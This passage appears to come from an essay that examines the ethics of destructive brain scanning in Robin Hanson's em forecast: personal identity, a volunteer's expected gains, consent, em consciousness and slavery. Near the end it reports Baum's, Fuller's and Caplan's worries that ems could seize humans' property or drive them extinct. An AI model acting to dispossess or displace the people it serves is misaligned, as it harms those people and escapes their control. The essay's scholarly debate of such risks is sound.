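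Hanson told Cerullo that there is no "reality" of personal identity, and that within wide limits people can choose what to count as themselves. His example is a guest who takes a drug at the start of a party that will stop her from remembering any of it later. As the party ends, she expects to carry on the next day with a gap in her memory, not to die. Hanson thinks ems can see the end of a spur in the same way, as a part of themselves they won't remember.

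The comparison works fairly well for spurs. A spur that ends after four hours loses those four hours, and another copy with all its earlier memories carries on. In a destructive scan, the em forgets almost nothing, so the scan does less damage to memory than the party does. But the scan destroys the volunteer's brain, while the party guest still has hers the next morning. The example shows that losing some memories need not be death, but it leaves open whether losing the brain is.

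If Hanson is right that people can choose whether to regard an em as themselves, then neither a volunteer who sincerely does so and signs nor someone who regards it as a stranger and refuses is making a mistake. His view therefore can't reassure anyone who doesn't already share the volunteer's attitude. He expects competition to favour ems who take endings lightly, but that would make the attitude common without making it correct. Whether it is correct matters a great deal to a person deciding whether to be scanned, even if Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, is right that the answer is almost irrelevant to the forecast because some ems will think this way and they will take the jobs.

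In a blog post replying to one of his reviewers, Hanson says that only half of the people who imagine entering a *Star Trek* transporter see the person who comes out as themselves, while almost everyone who imagines coming out sees the person who went in as themselves. He cites no survey, but if he is right, nearly every em will say that it survived, whether or not the original died. Later volunteers will probably find this testimony persuasive, though it is very weak evidence of whether they would survive.

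### Would the em be the same person?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives one argument on each side. The argument that the volunteer dies begins with a harmless scanner that copies Dave. There are now two conscious beings, and it is natural to say that the one with the biological brain is Dave and the other is a copy. If the digital one isn't Dave while the brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn it into him.

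To see why the volunteer might survive, suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Losing 1% doesn't seem to kill him, so after 100 months he should still be alive, with no biological brain. The engineers could also make the replacements over hours or seconds. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which looks much like a destructive upload.

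Chalmers thinks both arguments have decent replies. An optimist can say that the harmless scan splits Dave in two, and that he survives in both. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages are what keep Dave alive, so skipping them kills him. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He considers gradual replacement the safest method, but the early scanners Hanson expects could not do it.

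Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement is no safer in this respect. They suppose that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. Even gradual replacement moves each neuron's work to a device tens of micrometres away, and over a whole brain these jumps add up to hundreds of kilometres. They argue that if these jumps are harmless, a jump of a few metres across an operating room should be too. They also see no reason why replacement should become fatal at any particular speed. Finishing in 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day means replacing a million every second.

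They conclude that either both methods preserve the person or neither does. Someone who thinks a person is a living animal can accept every step of their argument and still conclude that both methods kill. They also assume that if two brains are physically identical, it doesn't matter how each came about, but people care about the history of some objects, such as paintings.

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) starts from that difference. A novel survives if someone copies it and burns the manuscript, but if someone copies a painting and burns the canvas, only a reproduction survives. Goldwater argues that a scan can preserve a mind only if minds are like novels, abstract things that can exist in many copies at once. He says the leading theories of personal identity, including the theory that memories hold a person together, assume that minds aren't like this. He also rejects Chalmers'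 second argument, because replacing a brain's parts where they are doesn't send information to a separate object, so surviving it is no reason to expect to survive a scan.

Goldwater's reply may draw too sharp a distinction, because each replacement device has to copy what its neuron does before taking over. He takes no side on whether the volunteer is like a novel or a painting, but the answer matters for the em economy. If she is like a novel, all 20 million copies are equally her, and deleting one is like losing one printed copy. If she is like a painting, she dies on the table and 20 million ems wrongly believe that they are her.

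Other philosophers disagree too. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 of them about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate out of new matter. In that survey, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies. In the 2020 edition, which included a question about uploading itself, just over half answered that the person dies and just over a quarter that the person survives.

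### One volunteer's choice

A volunteer would have to decide without waiting for philosophers to agree on whether she would survive. To illustrate the decision with invented numbers, suppose the scan has a 0.5 chance of producing a working em, and she is 0.4 confident that the em would be her. If it works and the em is her, she gets 50 em years, each worth 0.8 of a human year to her because ems work most of the time. Her expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 × 0.8 = 8 human years, and she would give up the rest of her biological life.

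| Assumptions | Expected gain | Net result with 2 years left | Net result with 40 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 years | +6 | −32 |
| 100 em years instead of 50 | 16 years | +14 | −24 |
| Confidence of 0.04 instead of 0.4 | 0.8 years | −1.2 | −39.2 |
| Scan certain to work, em certain to be her | 40 years | +38 | 0 |

The scan is a good bet for a dying person unless she is nearly sure that the em would be someone else. It is a bad bet for the healthy person, who would only break even if she were certain that the em would be her. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that an em's useful career lasts perhaps a subjective century, the figure used in the second row. At the original odds, she would need 250 em years to break even. That isn't absurd, since Hanson expects ems to have indefinite lifespans. But he also expects them typically to run at a thousand times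 human speed, so 250 em years would take three months, and he doesn't try to forecast what happens after the first year or two.

The healthy person would also do better to wait. If she lives her 40 years and has the scan when she is dying, she can expect about 48 years in all. Sudden death or dementia might ruin her brain first, but the scanners will probably have improved by the time she needs one. Scanning people at the peak of their careers is therefore a poor way to extend their lives, and the case for it depends on what they could achieve as ems by being scanned early.

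The calculation counts the life of only one em. If all the copies are her, she could add up their years and get an enormous total. But no copy would experience more than its own years, and 20 million copies each living one afternoon at the same time would do little for someone who wants to see the next century. Hanson would also understand the 0.4 differently. If there is no fact about whether the em is her, the number can only measure how far she thinks of it as herself.

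In his 2014 paper *Ethics of Brain Emulations*, Anders Sandberg considers whether anyone could give informed consent to destructive brain scanning. He compares volunteering while alive to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "failure", because even a successful scan can't guarantee that the volunteer will experience anything afterwards. He thinks terminal patients would have the stronger claim to be allowed to choose it, and the table supports the same conclusion.

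### Adding up everyone's years

Hanson told Cerullo that if em lives are worth anywhere near as much as ours, the huge number of ems suggests that their world contains great value. The same reasoning can be used to test whether the first scans are worth it, though this test is not Hanson's own. Suppose we count all 1,000 originals as dead and each loses 40 years of life, for a total loss of 40,000 years. If 10 billion ems then live for one year each, and an em year is worth 0.8 of a human year, the gain is equivalent to 8 billion human years, or 200,000 times the loss.

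However, this calculation would justify almost anything. The result is the same if the 1,000 people refuse and a company scans them by force. Kidnapping and scanning a million people would take away 40 million years of life, only half a percent of the gain. Requiring consent therefore needs a separate justification, such as the principle that only the person herself may choose to risk her life. Under that principle, volunteers may go ahead regardless of the 8 billion years, which also don't justify overruling a refusal.

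Hanson's forecast includes people who could not give valid consent. In *The Future of Slavery*, he writes that destructive scans of "the most promising young children" will follow soon after those of the high-income volunteers. He is forecasting this, not recommending it. A healthy ten-year-old has perhaps 70 years to lose, and parents' authority to consent to risky treatment depends on its being good for the child. Scanning 1,000 such children would raise the loss in the sum to 70,000 years, which is still trivial beside 8 billion.

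The sum also counts creating a new person as the same kind of gain as extending an existing person's life. Many philosophers deny this, because an em that is never created cannot miss out on anything. The sum also attributes the whole em population to the originals. If scans of dying people could have started the same economy a few years later, the healthy volunteers only made it start sooner.

Caplan (2016) asked Hanson to score some possible futures, and Hanson used a scale from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best. He gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to reaching the em era with a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans went extinct a year into that era, he lowered the score only to 4.9. Caplan replied that this extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would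 not make up for it. Hanson answered in the comments that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge.

That is a fair reply to the charge of indifference. But a thousand dead volunteers would be too few to register on this scale, so it can't help anyone decide how to treat them. Hanson also said that his personal values should not affect how people judge the book, which he wrote as an expert on facts. He is right, since the accuracy of a forecast doesn't depend on which trade-offs the forecaster would accept.

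### Whether ems would feel anything

If ems have no experiences, the 8 billion years are worth nothing and only the 40,000 lost years count. Caplan suspects that ems would have none. In his June 2016 review on Econlib, he wrote that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind", citing how little the book says about the biological humans of the em era. In a follow-up, Caplan (2016) argued that this choice makes sense only if ems are conscious. Hanson answered that very little happens to biological humans in that period, so giving them equal space would have made a very short book.

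When Cerullo asked directly whether ems would be conscious, Hanson predicted that they would argue that they were, even more articulately than we do, and that nearly everyone who dealt with them would be persuaded. "I'll be with the majority," he added. His answer predicts what people will believe but doesn't show that ems would be conscious, because an unfeeling copy of an articulate person would argue just as well.

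Chalmers has a better argument. Suppose again that engineers replace a brain bit by bit and the person behaves normally throughout. Consciousness could vanish when they replace one particular neuron, but that seems very unlikely. It could fade gradually, but then at some stage the person would have lost half of their experience, such as all colour, without noticing. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most probably stays. The argument requires parts that do everything the neurons did, so it gives less reason to think a crude early em would be conscious. Caplan mostly just asks why mere simulations would be conscious.

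Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks and reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in 2017, takes a position between them. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, he accepts that there is some reason to expect uploads to be conscious. But the science is far from settled, and he counts the chance that they would not be conscious as a reason against uploading. This chance hardly matters in the calculation above, where the gain exceeds the loss if the probability that ems have lives like ours is greater than 1 in 200,000. It matters much more to a volunteer, who has only one life to lose. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that ems feel nothing, she can't be more than 50% confident of surviving as one.

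Caplan calls an age of unconscious ems "a great outcome", because humans would be fabulously rich and the ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. The sum leaves out that wealth, which is a real benefit, but if he is right that ems are unconscious, every healthy volunteer died to provide it.

### The people who are never scanned

A volunteer can accept a risk to her own life, but not on behalf of everyone else. Baum thinks that very clever uploads would find a way to take all biological humans' income, which could drive humans to extinction. The sociologist Steve Fuller, in a review for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies* that Hanson quotes on his blog, compares how ems would probably treat humans with how humans treat other primates. He argues that as ems change, they may struggle to relate to human needs and become negligent.

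Hanson replied that he imagines ems and humans relating roughly as workers and retired people do today, who share the same laws and financial institutions. He also thinks that people identify much more with their ancestors than with their descendants, so ems should feel closer to us than we feel to them. He concedes that with enough change ems could see humans more as we see animals, and that nobody knows what will follow the em era.

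In his Econlib review, Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, and ems live through millennia in one human year, the chance of a seizure in that year is about 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. The 0.5% is a guess, but Caplan's point about speed is sound, because even rare disasters become likely when so many generations fit into a year.

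### What a copy can agree to

Hanson expects ems to accept their work partly because most of them would remember agreeing to it before the copy was made. How much that agreement counts depends on whether the em is the same person as the volunteer. If it isn't, the scan kills the volunteer and creates a new person, who remembers agreeing but never consented to anything.

Even a spur that agreed in the morning to end by evening might change its mind in the afternoon. Patients in medical trials can withdraw, and a spur would need the same right for its consent to mean much. But an employer with thousands of spurs on a schedule would have a reason to refuse that right.

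Alexander worries about how employers would find workers who agree. He writes that an em economy could ignore the moral horror of 99% of the population by copying the 1% who are fine with something. Those ems might be sincere, but their unanimity would not be evidence that deletion is harmless, because employers would have picked them for thinking so. He also imagines bosses controlling the reward centres of their workers' brains so that the workers never want to think about anything but the task. Consent from such workers would be worthless. Hanson writes in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he considers extreme submission implausible.

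Caplan expects employers to disregard consent. He predicts that most ems would effectively be slaves, because few people would see them as human and the law would treat them accordingly. An employer could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to find out what they can achieve, then threaten all the others with horrible pain if they achieve less. If ems turn out to be conscious after all, Caplan says, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish".

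Hanson replies that pain motivates people mainly in routine physical work, and that the most productive people today work for other reasons. Caplan answers that those people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. A reader, Peter McCluskey, pointed out a practical difficulty for Caplan: a human owner who checked on ems once a day would leave them alone for three or four of their years at a time.

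In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson surveys the history of slavery and finds that slaves were usually a minority. Controlling slaves entirely through pain suited work such as mining and picking cotton, but owners gave more freedom and some income to slaves with complex jobs. He expects most em jobs to be complex, so lending ems money and collecting the debt should work about as well as owning them. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that some of Hanson's historical statements are wrong. For example, Hanson puts slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but the figure in 1860 was about a third. The mistake makes slavery look rarer than it was, though the argument about complex jobs doesn't depend on it.

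Hanson says the first volunteers would not expect slavery, because they would live in a world that forbids it. But he admits he can't offer much assurance that attitudes won't change. If the law ever allowed slavery, he adds, copies of a single productive enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector.
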